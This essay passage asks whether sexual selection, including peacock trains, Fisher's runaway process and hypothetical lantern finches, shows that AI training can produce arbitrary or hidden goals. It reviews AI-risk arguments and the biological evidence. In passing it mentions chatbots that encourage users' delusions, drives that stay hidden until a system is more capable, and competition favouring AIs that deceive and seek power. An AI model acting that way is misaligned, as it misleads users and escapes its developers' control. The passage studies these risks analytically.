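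In an interview with Clearer Thinking, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares compares the theory that ancient humans cared about reproduction itself with the theory that they cared about things that happened to lead to it. Both predict that cleverer humans would have had more children at the time, so the fact that they did supports neither. The theories make different predictions about people with modern technology. If people cared about reproduction itself, they would compete for places in sperm and egg banks as fiercely as they compete over education, but they invented birth control instead.

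Soares reasons about AI in the same way. A model that behaves helpfully in training may care about the right things, or it may have strange drives that happened to produce helpful behaviour. He therefore looks at cases where the two would lead to different behaviour. One of his examples is chatbots that encourage a user's delusions even though, when asked, they say such a user should get some sleep.

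Hanson objects that the argument "proves too much". He reasons that if nobody can predict what a mind will want after selection or training has changed it, people should fear their own distant descendants as much as AI, since culture will change them too. He also suspects that past training allows some predictions. One commenter on the review replies that most random changes to an engine's blueprint would ruin the engine, but engineers who understand engines can improve it. This answers Hanson only if people can guide their descendants' values much better than developers can guide an AI's.

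Besides unpredictability, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that some unwanted drives will stay hidden until a system is more capable, has reflected on its own aims or has built other systems. They accept that the situation would be different if every such problem appeared early and had an easy solution. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* grants that the concern about alien drives has "real force" but finds it less worrying than they do, especially for AIs of intermediate capability.

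### A drive is not yet a final goal

A peahen has modest intelligence, and her preference is more a drive than a final goal: she tends to respond in a certain way when a male displays. Her preference can show that selection produces arbitrary drives, but not what would happen to such a drive in a mind able to examine it, weigh it against other drives and perhaps give it up.

Describing sexual selection as an optimizer inside natural selection does not remove this difficulty. In that description, evolution produced animals that choose their mates, and their choices then became a selective force with its own criteria. Tim Tyler makes a similar point in a video that presents mate choice as an example of intelligent agents choosing the criteria that guide evolution. But the inner optimizer here is a population of choosers acting over many generations. It can lengthen the peacock's train far beyond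 anything one peahen has in mind, so no individual need hold the "goal" of long trains.

Humans are better evidence on this point because they plan well and can understand where their drives came from. Many people know that their appetites evolved by helping their ancestors leave descendants, yet few make leaving descendants their overriding aim. Evidently, an intelligent creature's goals need not match what the process that produced it selected for. But the drives in Soares's main examples, hunger and sex, had obvious uses.

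The peahen may have an arbitrary preference without much capacity to plan, while humans plan well but have a taste for sugar that was once useful. Neither is a clear case of a capable planner with an arbitrary final goal. The human love of music, which AI Frontiers also mentions, might be one, but only if music never served a purpose, which is hard to establish.

### From one case to a general rule

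One clear case of an arbitrary mate preference would show only that such preferences are possible. Someone deciding how much to worry about AI training also needs to know how often optimization leaves goals undetermined.

Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that optimization often leaves goals open and that it rarely does. The reader then learns that biologists have found a convincing case of an arbitrary mate preference. Say that the probability of this discovery is 0.9 if optimization often leaves goals open and 0.6 if it rarely does. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "often" becomes

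0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

The discovery has moved the reader only from 50 to 60 percent. A reader who began at 20 percent would move to 27 percent.

These numbers are only illustrative, but the second should be high because evolution has run in so many species that even rare outcomes will occur somewhere. If only one species in a hundred had an arbitrary preference, the chance that at least one of a thousand independent species had one would still be more than 99.99 percent. The figure of 0.6 allows for biologists overlooking such cases or failing to prove them.

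A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the probability from 60 to 69 percent. Another ornamented bird would not be fully independent evidence, because the same kind of process produced it. The human sweet tooth is a somewhat different example, but it is also a product of natural selection.

A randomly chosen species would be much more informative. Suppose "often" means that half of all species have an arbitrary preference, and "rarely" means that one in twenty do. Finding an arbitrary preference in one such species would then raise the probability of "often" from 50 to 91 percent. This figure applies to evolution, and how far it applies to AI depends on how closely training resembles selection.

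*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* also argues from frequency but reaches the opposite conclusion. If optimization commonly produced intelligent creatures whose goals worked against reproduction, the historical record should contain many species that became intelligent and then died out, and it appears to contain none. But this test detects only goals harmful enough to destroy a species. Peafowl have survived with their preference for showy trains, and many other species could have arbitrary preferences that a record of extinctions would not show.

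Writers on AI choose their animal examples selectively. They mention the peacock because its train is spectacular and seems useless, but even the preference for this train may not be arbitrary. Marion Petrie found that peacocks with larger eyespots had offspring that survived better, which Carleton University's *Choosing between two males* takes as a sign that the train reliably indicates a male's quality. One reader of Kidd's essay suggested that a long-trained male's daughters may also benefit, by inheriting his general ability to survive without having to grow the train themselves.

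Choosing famous examples could bias the sample in either direction. People may remember the peacock because its train looks pointless, which would make arbitrary preferences seem more common than they are. But in simulations by Henshaw and his co-authors, ornaments that depended more on a male's quality were more likely to become exaggerated. If real ornaments evolve the same way, the most spectacular ones are less likely than average to be arbitrary. The best examples of preferences for uninformative ornaments may then be in species whose ornaments attract little attention.

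## The view that mate choice says little about AI goals

Even if a peahen's taste is arbitrary, it may be weak evidence about AI goals, because training a model may be too unlike evolving a bird. Most writers who argue this way are responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's broader argument from human evolution. Some of these writers' objections are stronger when applied to mate choice, and others are weaker.

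### Did evolution have a target?

The argument from human evolution starts from the premise that evolution optimized humans for genetic fitness, yet humans came to want other things. Sotala (2023) rejects this premise in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, arguing that selection favours particular traits and that fitness only measures how strongly it favours them.

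Sotala's example is a breeder who likes pale moths. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a gene for pale colour, 48 have one pale copy and one copy of a gene for dark colour, and 16 have two dark copies. The breeder mates all the moths with two pale copies, three-quarters of those with one, and half of those with none. The pale gene's share rises from 60 to 67.5 percent. If each chosen moth contributes 100 sperm or eggs, each original copy of the pale gene leaves an average of 45 new copies, and each copy of the dark gene leaves 32.5. These numbers are the fitnesses of the two genes, and they measure how much the breeding favoured each one. But the breeder wanted pale moths, so it would be odd to say that the breeder was aiming for high fitness.

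The traits that natural selection favours keep changing. When factory soot darkened English cities, birds had more trouble spotting dark moths, and dark moths became common. When the air cleared, pale moths took over again. Some bacteria make both a toxin and its antidote, which helps them while most of their neighbours are vulnerable. Once only immune bacteria survive, the toxin wastes energy and selection removes it. The antidote then becomes useless and disappears too, which makes the toxin useful again. Sotala concludes that evolution never trained humans towards one goal, whereas developers can train an AI towards the same goal throughout. Humans mostly still want what selection made them want, such as children who survive, and Sotala takes this as weak evidence that an AI's trained goals would last too.

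In the best reply, a commenter on the essay argues that the target also changes when AI systems learn by competing with one another. A program that learns the board game Go this way may first succeed with a trick that works only on weak opponents. Once the opponents learn to defend against it, training stops rewarding the trick. The commenter also denies that evolution selects traits at random. Moths turned dark because dark moths survived better, so survival and reproduction seem closer to the real target than any colour does.

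Sotala answers that training always rewards the Go program for winning, while selection on the bacteria reverses direction. The two agree that a drive can persist after its effects have changed. They disagree about how far human evolution supports the stronger claim that a trained system will, by default, depart drastically from what its developers intended.

Sotala's objection fits mate choice better than it fits human appetite. Sweetness indicated energy, but there was no right colour for the lantern finches to prefer, so they could not prefer the wrong one. The finches still show that what selection favours can change without an outside cause such as soot.

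### Two levels of learning

Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that evolution and AI training are different kinds of process. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly leap ahead and the methods for keeping it safe stop working. Pope mainly denies that human history supports this prediction, but the argument also applies to goals.

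Evolution shapes the genome, which builds a brain with certain built-in rewards. The animal then learns throughout its life, and most of what it learns dies with it. Pope estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion small updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step. Developers instead directly adjust the network that will later do the work, and they choose its examples and rewards. Pope uses ice cream to illustrate the difference in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Early humans had no ice cream, so evolution could not penalise a taste for it, but developers who notice that a model has an unwanted taste can train against it.

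Pope gives the example of a car maker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers can learn nothing from this, since they don't use landmines. By the same reasoning, an outcome in evolution is no evidence about AI if we know what caused it and AI development lacks that cause.

In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue, one character replies that evolution and AI training do differ, but thinks the differences don't affect the lesson, because evolution is our only example of an optimization process that produced a general intelligence. This is a good reply if the lesson is only that a system's goals can differ from what the process selected for. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, which rejects most uses of the comparison, accepts that much. It adds that direct evidence about AI systems should now outweigh any analogy, just as evidence from a war already under way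 is a better guide to its casualties than the average of past wars.

The two-level objection is weaker against mate preferences that are largely inborn. In Enquist and Arak's simulations, selection acted directly on the connections of the network that made the choices, with no lifetime learning in between, and hidden preferences still appeared. This process resembles AI training more closely than the evolution of human values does.

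Pope's point about causes is more serious. Fisher's process relies on a genetic correlation, and an AI model has no genes. But in Bailey and Moore's model, social experience could take the place of that correlation, so the lack of genes does not by itself rule out a similar process in AI. AI training would need some other link through which the model being selected can change the process that selects it.

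### Could anyone have predicted the peacock?

In a January 2026 comment on *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Falk Lieder argues that the taste for ice cream was foreseeable, contrary to Yudkowsky and Soares. In his account, any creature with limited brainpower needs quick ways to detect that it has reached a useful subgoal, such as finding energy-rich food. A quick detector checks only a few features and is precise only about the differences that mattered while it evolved, so anything new that shares those features will set it off. Lieder thinks developers could use the same reasoning to predict where a model will go wrong, then either prevent the failure or keep the model away from inputs likely to cause it.

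Erich Grunewald replied that this works for ice cream, sucralose and contraception, but apparently not for the peacock's tail. He also doubted that anyone could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism from natural selection alone.

Some ornaments, such as the guppy's orange spots and the túngara frog's deep chucks, fit Lieder's account. Basolo's fourth condition for sensory bias requires this kind of prediction.

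The account predicts less in cases where selection never tested the detector. The female finch in the earlier toy network had two light-sensitive cells that no male had lit. Lieder could predict that she would respond somehow to a male who lit them, but not whether she would like him.

It also has trouble once the detector itself evolves, though how much depends on the case. In the stable version of Lande's model, someone who knew the females' original bias could have predicted where their taste would settle. In the runaway version, that person would have needed to measure the starting point very precisely and to know what would eventually stop the process. Lieder's point therefore extends to many ornaments, but not to those produced by a runaway.

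### Does competition narrow goals?

Another objection is that even if training gives an AI a strange goal, the goal would not last. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, grants that strange minds are possible and that intelligence does not bring human morality with it. But it rejects the idea that an AI able to reflect on and improve itself would remain devoted to something as trivial as paperclips.

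The essay's reason is competition. An AI that wants only paperclips must preserve its concept of a paperclip as its understanding of the world changes. It must also resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable, and defend itself against rivals that pursue general ability directly. This takes effort that the rivals can spend elsewhere. The essay argues that the winners in the long run will have goals that "natively route through intelligence", meaning that becoming more capable is part of what they want. It does not expect such winners to be kind to humans.

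The essay responds to people who dismiss a rocket company as a "peacock tail", an old primate drive for status and exploration that misfires in a world of advanced technology. It argues that a drive that leads to rockets and abstract mathematics has not stayed fixed, so there is no clear reason to expect an AI's goals to be more rigid. But people who seek status through rockets may want it as much as their ancestors did and only have new ways to get it, in which case their final goal has not changed.

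Several commenters objected that the orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones arise. One said it is trivially false that competition makes every goal equally likely, and that the thesis never claimed this. This is a correct defence of the thesis, since Bostrom makes a claim only about possibility. But it does not refute the essay's own claim, which matters more to anyone worried about the systems that companies will actually build.

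Other commenters challenged the claim itself. One pointed out that ants are very successful without much intelligence, and that swarms of simple programs that copy themselves easily might outcompete clever ones. Another asked what would happen if one AI defeated all its rivals and so escaped competition. The essayist considers this the strongest objection, and replies that such an AI would still need intelligence to repair itself, control its successors and prepare for threats it could not foresee.

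A further problem is that fierce competition among male finches does nothing to narrow what females want, because the males are competing to satisfy the females' taste. Competition pushes all competitors in a similar direction when success depends on something none of them controls, such as the supply of berries, but when success depends on being chosen, it rewards whatever the choosers happen to like.

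The models also partly support the essay, because selection on the choosers narrows their preferences. In Lande's model, even a small fitness penalty for choosing reduced the line of equilibria to a single point. How far competition narrows AI goals may therefore depend on whether a strange goal puts an AI at a disadvantage, and whether that disadvantage decides which systems survive.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, also expects competition to favour some traits over others, but is more specific about the danger. He expects rivalry between companies and between armed forces to favour AI agents that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power. If he is right, AI goals would be dangerous but not arbitrary, so the peacock would be a poor analogy for them.

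### The breeder comparison

In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Maarten Boudry responds to Hendrycks that the outcome of selection depends on who controls reproduction. He used dogs as an example in an earlier essay. Dogs vary, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of puppies, so they evolve by selection. Yet most are friendly, because breeders want friendly dogs and don't let aggressive ones breed. Similarly, people still decide which AI systems to develop and release.

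The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels draw a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*. They contrast "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. Boudry thinks they overstate how close AI is to an ecosystem. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying affordable protection against serious harm. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but say regulators cannot apply it without measurable thresholds.

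The AI researcher Paul Christiano considers breeding a better analogy for AI training than natural selection is. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he imagines breeders who select humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction. He thinks these traits would probably hold up across the present range of human behaviour and might fail only at abilities far beyond it.

The best reply is that breeders control only the traits they check. Pug breeders got the flat faces they wanted, and breathing problems came with them. Natural selection gives a similar example. A tiger's coat looks vivid orange to humans, but the tiger's prey can hardly tell orange from green, so nothing selected against the colour. AI developers may likewise get the behaviour they test for, along with traits that no test detects. Unlike dog breeders, they also don't start with something whose basic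 nature is already familiar.

This reply shows how a breeder can get unintended results, but those results need not be arbitrary. A breeder who sticks to one standard will get the trait it describes, and a second breeder with the same standard will get much the same trait. Breeding is more like mate choice if the breeder's standard changes as the animals change.

Suppose someone keeps lantern finches in an aviary, safe from hawks, and chooses which males breed. Patch width is again measured from the best width for survival in the wild. The average patch starts at 0 mm and the breeder's ideal at 5 mm. The breeder's choices pull the patch towards the ideal as strongly as female choice did in the earlier example, so *b* = (*y* − *z*)/25, where *y* is now the breeder's ideal. The heritable variance of the patch is still 1. The breeder's ideal may also widen as the breeder gets used to wider patches.

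| Shift in the ideal per 1 mm of wider patch | Average patch after 100 generations | After 300 generations | Final width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 4.3 mm | 5.0 mm | 5 mm |
| 0.5 mm | 6.3 mm | 9.5 mm | 10 mm |
| 1 mm | 10.0 mm | 30.0 mm | None; widens at a steady rate |
| 1.2 mm | 12.3 mm | 57.8 mm | None; widens faster and faster |

A breeder with a fixed ideal gets the patch they wanted. If the ideal shifts by half a millimetre for each millimetre the patch widens, the patch stops at twice the width of the original ideal. A breeder who always wants 5 mm more than the current average never reaches the ideal, because it shifts by a full millimetre for each millimetre the patch widens. In the wild, predators would pull the patch back, so the ideal would have to shift by more than 1.25 mm per millimetre to cause runaway. Protecting the birds from predators in an aviary therefore makes runaway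 easier.

A shifting standard can also make the outcome depend on a small difference at the start. Suppose the shift is 1.2 mm, and one breeder's ideal starts 0.1 mm above the average while another's starts 0.1 mm below it. After about 760 generations, the first breeder's birds have patches 10 mm wider than at the start, and the second's have patches 10 mm narrower. Neither breeder initially wanted such a change. They could have prevented it by writing down the original ideal and measuring every bird against it.

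### An evaluator that changes with what it evaluates

Runaway selection requires an evaluator that changes together with what it evaluates. The evaluator determines which variants succeed, and it can be a female finch, a breeder or a program that scores an AI model's answers. Whether the comparison between mate choice and AI training holds depends on whether training meets this condition.

A moving target alone does not meet the condition. Soot changed which moths survived, but the moths had no effect on the soot. The Go program is a closer case because its opponents learn from playing against it, which changes which moves succeed, but the rules for winning stay the same. Sotala's critic is right that competitive training can have a moving target, but that does not make it similar to runaway. It would be more similar if the players also voted on who had won and learned what to admire from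 the games they watched.

An evaluator that changes with what it evaluates may still not produce runaway. Its standard must shift in the direction it has been favouring, and far enough to keep the pressure from fading. The breeder's ideal shifted in that direction, but only by half a millimetre, which was not enough.

If the evaluator in AI training stays fixed, mate choice adds little to what other examples already show. A model could still acquire a goal its developers never intended, as humans acquired a taste for sucralose, but runaway selection would not be the cause. If the evaluator learns from the outputs it scores, the comparison with mate choice is much stronger, even though AI training involves no genes or mates.

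Pope considers training riskier when it involves this kind of feedback. If AI systems keep refining their own training data, he argues, this allows "strange feedback loops that could take an AI away from human-compatible values". He still thinks the risk is manageable, because the immediate effect of training a model to act a certain way is to make similar actions more likely. He is less sure about the long-term effects of training new models on the outputs of older ones.

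Lande's model gives a reason to share that doubt. In the first generation, the patch widened equally in the stable and runaway populations, which differed only in how fast the preference rose. An observer who looked only at the males then could not have told which population would settle. To tell, they would have had to measure how far the females' preference moved each time the males changed.

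## Do preferred ornaments signal anything besides attractiveness?

All three explanations can account for lantern finches that prefer wide red patches, but they predict different things about the birds and their chicks.

| Question | Fisher's process | Mate quality | Sensory bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do wide-patched males have attractive sons? | Yes | Yes, if patch width is heritable | Not necessarily |
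| Do their mates raise more chicks, or healthier ones? | No | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Do genes for wide patches and for preferring them occur together? | Yes | Yes, if the benefit is genetic | Not necessarily |
| Do females respond to red outside mating? | No prediction | No prediction | Yes |

Fisher's process and good genes both predict that females who choose ornamented males will have attractive sons. To tell the two explanations apart, biologists have looked for other benefits of choosing these males.

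### What the offspring of attractive males inherit

Prokop, Michalczyk and colleagues (2012), in *Meta-analysis suggests choosy females get sexy sons more than “good genes”*, pooled 90 studies of 55 species. Most compared fathers' attractiveness with traits of their offspring, or estimated the genetic correlation between the two. The pooled results are on a scale where 0 means no relationship and small values nearly equal ordinary correlations. For example, 0.42 on this scale is a correlation of 0.40.

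For sexually selected traits, such as the ornaments of sons, the average was 0.420, so attractiveness is heritable. For life-history traits (survival, growth and reproduction), it was 0.006. Both results fit Fisher's process. But the average for physiological traits, such as immune function and bodily condition, was 0.400, which fits the good-genes hypothesis. The offspring of attractive males seemed to be in better condition without living longer or breeding more.

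The difference may be partly due to chance, since only 11 studies measured physiology and 49 measured life history. Life-history traits also trade off against one another. An animal that breeds heavily may die young, so neither trait alone is a good measure of fitness. The average for life history is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from −0.21 to 0.23. In 1999, Anders Møller and Rauno Alatalo found an average correlation of 0.122 between fathers' attractiveness and offspring survival in 22 species. Prokop and colleagues got 0.06 for survival, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.26. They found no survival benefit, but their data do not exclude one as large as Møller and Alatalo's.

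In many species, a female invests more in her young if their father is attractive, so his sons might grow large ornaments because they were well fed rather than because they inherited the trait. Artificial insemination and in vitro fertilisation remove this problem. In the studies that avoided it, the average relationship between a father's attractiveness and his offspring's life-history traits was still indistinguishable from zero. Only two of those studies, one on guppies and one on chickens, measured sexually selected traits in the offspring. The evidence that attractiveness is heritable therefore comes mostly from studies that could not fully separate the father's genes from the mother's care.

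### What the ornaments predict

Pollo, Lagisz and colleagues (2025) examined whether animals with more conspicuous ornaments, such as brighter colours, also did better in other ways. *Synthesis of nature's extravaganza* combined the data behind 41 earlier meta-analyses, a total of 7,428 effect sizes from 1,196 studies of 375 species. In a companion paper, *Reliability of meta-analyses in ecology and evolution*, they tried to reproduce the 41 meta-analyses and described the outcome as "(mostly) good news".

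| What a more conspicuous ornament goes with | Average correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness to the other sex | 0.329 | 0.233 to 0.419 |
| Better territory | 0.241 | 0.162 to 0.317 |
| Earlier arrival, pairing or breeding | 0.213 | 0.171 to 0.254 |
| Better body condition | 0.198 | 0.161 to 0.235 |
| More viable or higher-quality offspring | 0.164 | 0.123 to 0.205 |
| Greater reproductive success | 0.157 | 0.121 to 0.193 |
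| Resistance to parasites | 0.119 | 0.078 to 0.159 |
| Survival | 0.113 | 0.053 to 0.172 |
| More parental care | 0.080 | 0.022 to 0.136 |

The correlations averaged 0.165 across all measures of benefit and 0.174 across all measures of condition. These correlations are small. Suppose half of male finches survive the winter and half have wide patches. A correlation of 0.113 then means that about 56 percent of wide-patched males survive, against 44 percent of the others. If half of males find a mate, a correlation of 0.329 means that 66 percent of wide-patched males do, against 34 percent of the others. The true averages for benefits and condition are probably lower, because Pollo and colleagues found signs that positive results were more likely to be published.

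Some of these benefits could follow from attractiveness alone. A popular male pairs early and fathers many young whether or not he is healthy, and his young may do well because their mothers invest more in them. Pollo and colleagues could not separate the benefits a female receives directly from those her offspring inherit. They consider parental care perhaps the clearest evidence of a direct benefit, but its correlation is the weakest in the table. Attractiveness is less likely to explain the results on parasites, survival and territory, so many ornaments probably carry some information about the male.

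The same data allow a more specific test. If females prefer ornaments because they are informative, the ornaments they prefer most should be the most informative. Traits more strongly linked to attractiveness were also more strongly linked to benefits and to condition. The result for benefits is partly automatic, because a more attractive trait brings more matings and so more offspring. The result for condition does not have this flaw and is better evidence for the mate-quality view, although Pollo and colleagues warn that they had few data for either comparison.

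Very little of this kind of evidence comes from experiments. *Ornaments are equally informative in male and female birds* covers bird species in which both sexes have ornaments. The average effect size for condition and fitness combined was 0.22 in males and 0.19 in females, but only 57 of the 981 effect sizes came from experiments.

### From a correlation to a cause

Almost any ornament that takes resources to grow will be larger in animals with resources to spare, regardless of how the preference for it began. A small positive correlation between ornament size and health therefore does not show that the preference evolved because of that correlation.

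Suppose that 100 of 200 male finches happen to live near good berry bushes. Of these well-fed males, 80 grow wide patches, but only 20 of the 100 hungry males do. With a narrow patch, a well-fed male has a 65 percent chance of surviving the winter and a hungry male has a 40 percent chance. A wide patch lowers either chance by 5 points. The number of survivors in each group is then:

wide-patched: 80 × 0.60 + 20 × 0.35 = 55 of 100

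narrow-patched: 20 × 0.65 + 80 × 0.40 = 45 of 100

The correlation between patch width and survival is 0.10, almost as high as the average that Pollo and colleagues found, even though growing a wide patch makes any male more likely to die. A female can therefore learn something about a male from his patch. But if males provide only sperm, and chicks do not inherit their father's luck with berry bushes, this information is useless to her, and she gains only attractive sons by choosing a wide patch.

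Even a useful correlation may have arisen after the preference. Females might first have liked red because of the berries, and patches might have begun to reflect health only once they grew wide enough to be a burden. An average can also hide differences between ornaments. If one ornament in four had a correlation of 0.45 with survival and the rest had none, the average would again be about 0.11. In the simulations by Henshaw and his co-authors, the same species could evolve both informative and uninformative ornaments.

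The lack of a correlation doesn't prove that a preference is arbitrary either, since the best males may die young, and the preference may once have brought a direct benefit that has since disappeared.

### Do genes for ornament and preference go together?

Fisher's process requires a genetic correlation between ornament and preference. Biologists can test for one by breeding from males chosen for their ornaments and seeing whether the females' preferences change too. In 1994, Gerald Wilkinson and Paul Reillo reported such an experiment on stalk-eyed flies, whose eyes sit at the ends of long stalks. They bred one line for 13 generations from the males with the shortest eye spans relative to body length. Females of that line came to prefer males with short eye spans, while females from unselected lines preferred long ones. A year earlier, Theo Bakker had reported a positive genetic correlation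 in sticklebacks between the red color males develop in the breeding season and females' preference for it.

Several later studies found much weaker correlations. *Variation in signal–preference genetic correlations in Enchenopa treehoppers* (Fowler-Finn, Kilmer and colleagues, 2015) studied two species of small plant-feeding insects. Males court by sending vibrations through plant stems, and females reply to the signals they find attractive. The team played each female signals at 19 different pitches and took the one that drew the strongest response as her favourite. They checked whether brothers with high-pitched signals had sisters who preferred a high pitch. The correlation was weak or absent in both species. Some families still differed by up to half as much as similar species do, so there was variation for selection to act on.

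The fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* looks like a good candidate for Fisher's process, because females seem to gain only attractive sons from their choice. Ingleby, Hunt and Hosken (2013), in *Genotype-by-Environment Interactions for Female Mate Choice of Male Cuticular Hydrocarbons*, compared 20 inbred lines at two temperatures. They scored males' attractiveness by the waxy compounds on their bodies and measured how readily females accepted males. The four correlations between the two ranged from 0.10 to 0.38. All were positive, as Fisher's process predicts, but none was statistically significant.

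Ratterman, Rosenthal and colleagues (2013), in *Genetic Variation and Covariation in Male Attractiveness and Female Mating Preferences*, found a strong correlation of about 0.77 between male attractiveness and female choosiness across lines of a related fly, *D. melanogaster*. Females counted as choosier if their speed of mating varied more from one kind of male to another. But choosiness is different from the preference in Lande's model, which is the ornament size a female likes best. Neither Ratterman's team nor Ingleby's measured that preference.

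A review cited by Fowler-Finn and colleagues found a genetic correlation in more than 60 percent of the studies that looked for one. The figure was about 90 percent where preferences had medium or high genetic variation, and zero where they had little or none. But Greenfield, Alem and colleagues (2014), in *The dilemma of Fisherian sexual selection*, concluded from a meta-analysis that the correlations are rare and weak overall, and that Fisher's process may operate only intermittently. Both findings can be true, because many studies could detect a correlation at least once even if the average over all estimates is small.

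Most of the studies were also too small to detect the correlation reliably. A study needs about 195 families to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, even if each family's ornament and preference are known exactly. The treehopper study had 15 families of one species and 13 of the other, which gave it roughly a 10% chance. Small studies also exaggerate the correlations they detect, because only large estimates reach statistical significance. With ten lines, as in the *D. melanogaster* study, a correlation must exceed 0.63 to be significant. Sharma, Wilson and Hosken (2016), in *Fisher's sons' effect in sexual selection*, conclude that low statistical power is almost certainly why studies have so often failed to find the correlation.

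The breeding methods can also weaken the correlation researchers are trying to measure. Mate choice creates the correlation, but in many experiments the researchers choose which animals mate, as Hosken and Wilson point out in *The problem of measuring trait-preference correlations without disrupting them*. If the genes for ornament and preference are on different chromosomes, one generation of random mating halves the association between them. A correlation of 0.2 would then fall to about 0.1, and detecting it would take nearly 800 families instead of 195. Hosken and Wilson recommend letting the animals choose their mates and working out the parentage afterwards. The treehopper study largely avoided this problem because the researchers collected females that had already mated in the wild, so its weak result is more likely due to the small sample or a correlation that really is weak.

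### Simulations with realistic mate choice

Lande's model assumes that each female can choose from all the males in the population. In *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating*, Derek Roff and Daphne Fairbairn list 20 species in which biologists have counted how many males a female inspects. The average is 4.5 and the median is 2.9. Peahens inspect about three.

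Each simulated population had 10,000 animals, and each female inspected at most 5, 20 or 100 males before choosing one. Runaway never occurred when females had fixed ideals. Under each of the three rules females used to pick a mate, the genetic correlation stayed below 0.2 in at least 87 percent of the combinations of settings. The stable population of finches in the earlier example had a correlation of 0.2, so preferences in most of the simulated populations would follow the ornament even more slowly than the finches' preferences did.

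With relative preferences, where females want a male who exceeds the average, runaway always occurred if the ornament did not affect survival. If the ornament did affect survival, runaway never occurred when females inspected at most five males, but always occurred when they could inspect 20 or 100. In those cases, fewer than 1 percent of males eventually survived and the populations headed for extinction. Roff and Fairbairn suspect this reflects a flaw in the model, because in nature the growing difficulty of finding a suitable male would probably stop the process first.

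Runaway selection is therefore unlikely in species whose females inspect only a few males, unless the ornament does little harm. It is more plausible on leks, where a female can compare many males.

The simulations also show that a weak genetic correlation does not rule out runaway. With relative preferences and no natural selection on the ornament, the correlation never rose above 0.02, yet the ornament ran away in every simulation. The females' taste changed far less than the ornament did. Like the breeder who always wants a patch 5 mm wider than the current average, they kept preferring ornaments beyond the average, however far it had moved. A measured correlation near zero therefore counts against runaway only if females have fixed ideals.

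### Should arbitrary preference be the null model?

Because the evidence is so incomplete, much depends on what biologists assume until they know more. In 2010, Prum proposed using the Lande-Kirkpatrick model as the null model of mate choice, the one researchers keep until the data give them good reason to reject it. Biologists would then treat an ornament as merely attractive until someone showed that it signals something else.

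The proposal has some appeal because Fisher's process needs only genetic variation in ornament and preference and an initial push, conditions that Fowler-Finn and colleagues describe as common in nature. The process also operates when ornaments signal good genes, so a good-genes explanation adds a further claim, and it is reasonable to ask for evidence of that claim.

The philosopher Karen Kovaka (2020), in *Mate Choice and Null Models*, argues that even if biologists adopted the proposal, they could justify only more modest conclusions than Prum draws. A simple calculation shows how a null model can mislead biologists when samples are small. Suppose biologists study 100 ornaments, of which 50 have a correlation of 0.15 with health and 50 have none. They measure 50 males for each ornament and use the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. On average, they will detect only about 9 of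 the 50 informative ornaments and wrongly count two or three of the uninformative ones as informative. They will classify nearly 90 ornaments as merely attractive, though almost half of those will be informative. With 350 males per ornament, about one in six of the ornaments classified as merely attractive would be informative. Failing to reject the null model is therefore weak evidence that an ornament is arbitrary unless the study was large enough to detect a small correlation.

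Bausman and Halina (2018), in *Not null enough*, object to the same strategy in ecology and in research on animal minds. They argue that a hypothesis's simplicity does not justify scientists in labelling it "null" and then accepting it until someone refutes it. This objection applies to Prum's proposal if simplicity is the main reason for it. The Lande-Kirkpatrick model also makes the substantial assumption that choosing a mate does not reduce a female's survival or fertility.

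Kovaka also argues that the proposal is not yet useful in practice, because biologists cannot estimate the model's parameters well enough. Roff and Fairbairn, who describe the same difficulty, knew of no study that had tried to measure all the key parameters in one species. They found only four estimates of the genetic correlation between ornament and preference that put both on the same scale. The two for the collared flycatcher, 0.02 and 0.29, were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The others were 0.16 for the wax moth and 0.51 for a Texan cricket.

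Prum's demand for evidence that an ornament is informative is useful, but biologists can adopt it without presuming that the ornament is arbitrary. They can compare how well the rival explanations predict the same measurements.

### Measurements that would decide

The most useful measurement would be the lifetime reproductive success of both the sons and the daughters of ornamented males. In the lantern finch, researchers could assign fathers to females at random and use artificial insemination, so that mothers could not respond to the father's patch. Daughters have no patch, so if the daughters of wide-patched males leave more young than other females, the patch must predict something besides attractiveness. If they don't, the patch could still predict something else, because some genes that help sons harm daughters. Researchers could therefore assign mates at random to some of the sons.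 If sons of wide-patched males do better only when females can choose, their advantage comes from being attractive.

To test for direct benefits, researchers need a different experiment, in which they paint males' patches wider or narrower before females choose. If naturally wide-patched males are better fathers, their mates should raise more chicks even when the males' patches have been painted to look narrow. Mothers may work harder for a male who looks attractive, so the researchers would also have to record how much food each parent brings.

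The disadvantages of choosing matter just as much. Researchers could measure them by comparing the survival and egg production of females who search among several males with those of females given one male at random. If searching reduces a female's fitness by 2 percent and having attractive sons raises it by only 1 percent, Fisher's process alone cannot maintain the amount of searching she does.

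To test the genetics, biologists would need several hundred families whose parents had chosen each other freely. They would also need to test each female repeatedly with different males to learn whether she has a fixed ideal or compares males with each other. They could then tell whether runaway selection is likely by counting how many males she normally visits.

These experiments would show what maintains the preference now, but not how it began. To investigate its origin, biologists could test for sensory bias using Basolo's conditions. They would predict from the birds' eyes and diet which colours females should like, then paint patches of those colours on males of related species that have never had such patches.

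## Would evolution reach the same preferences twice?

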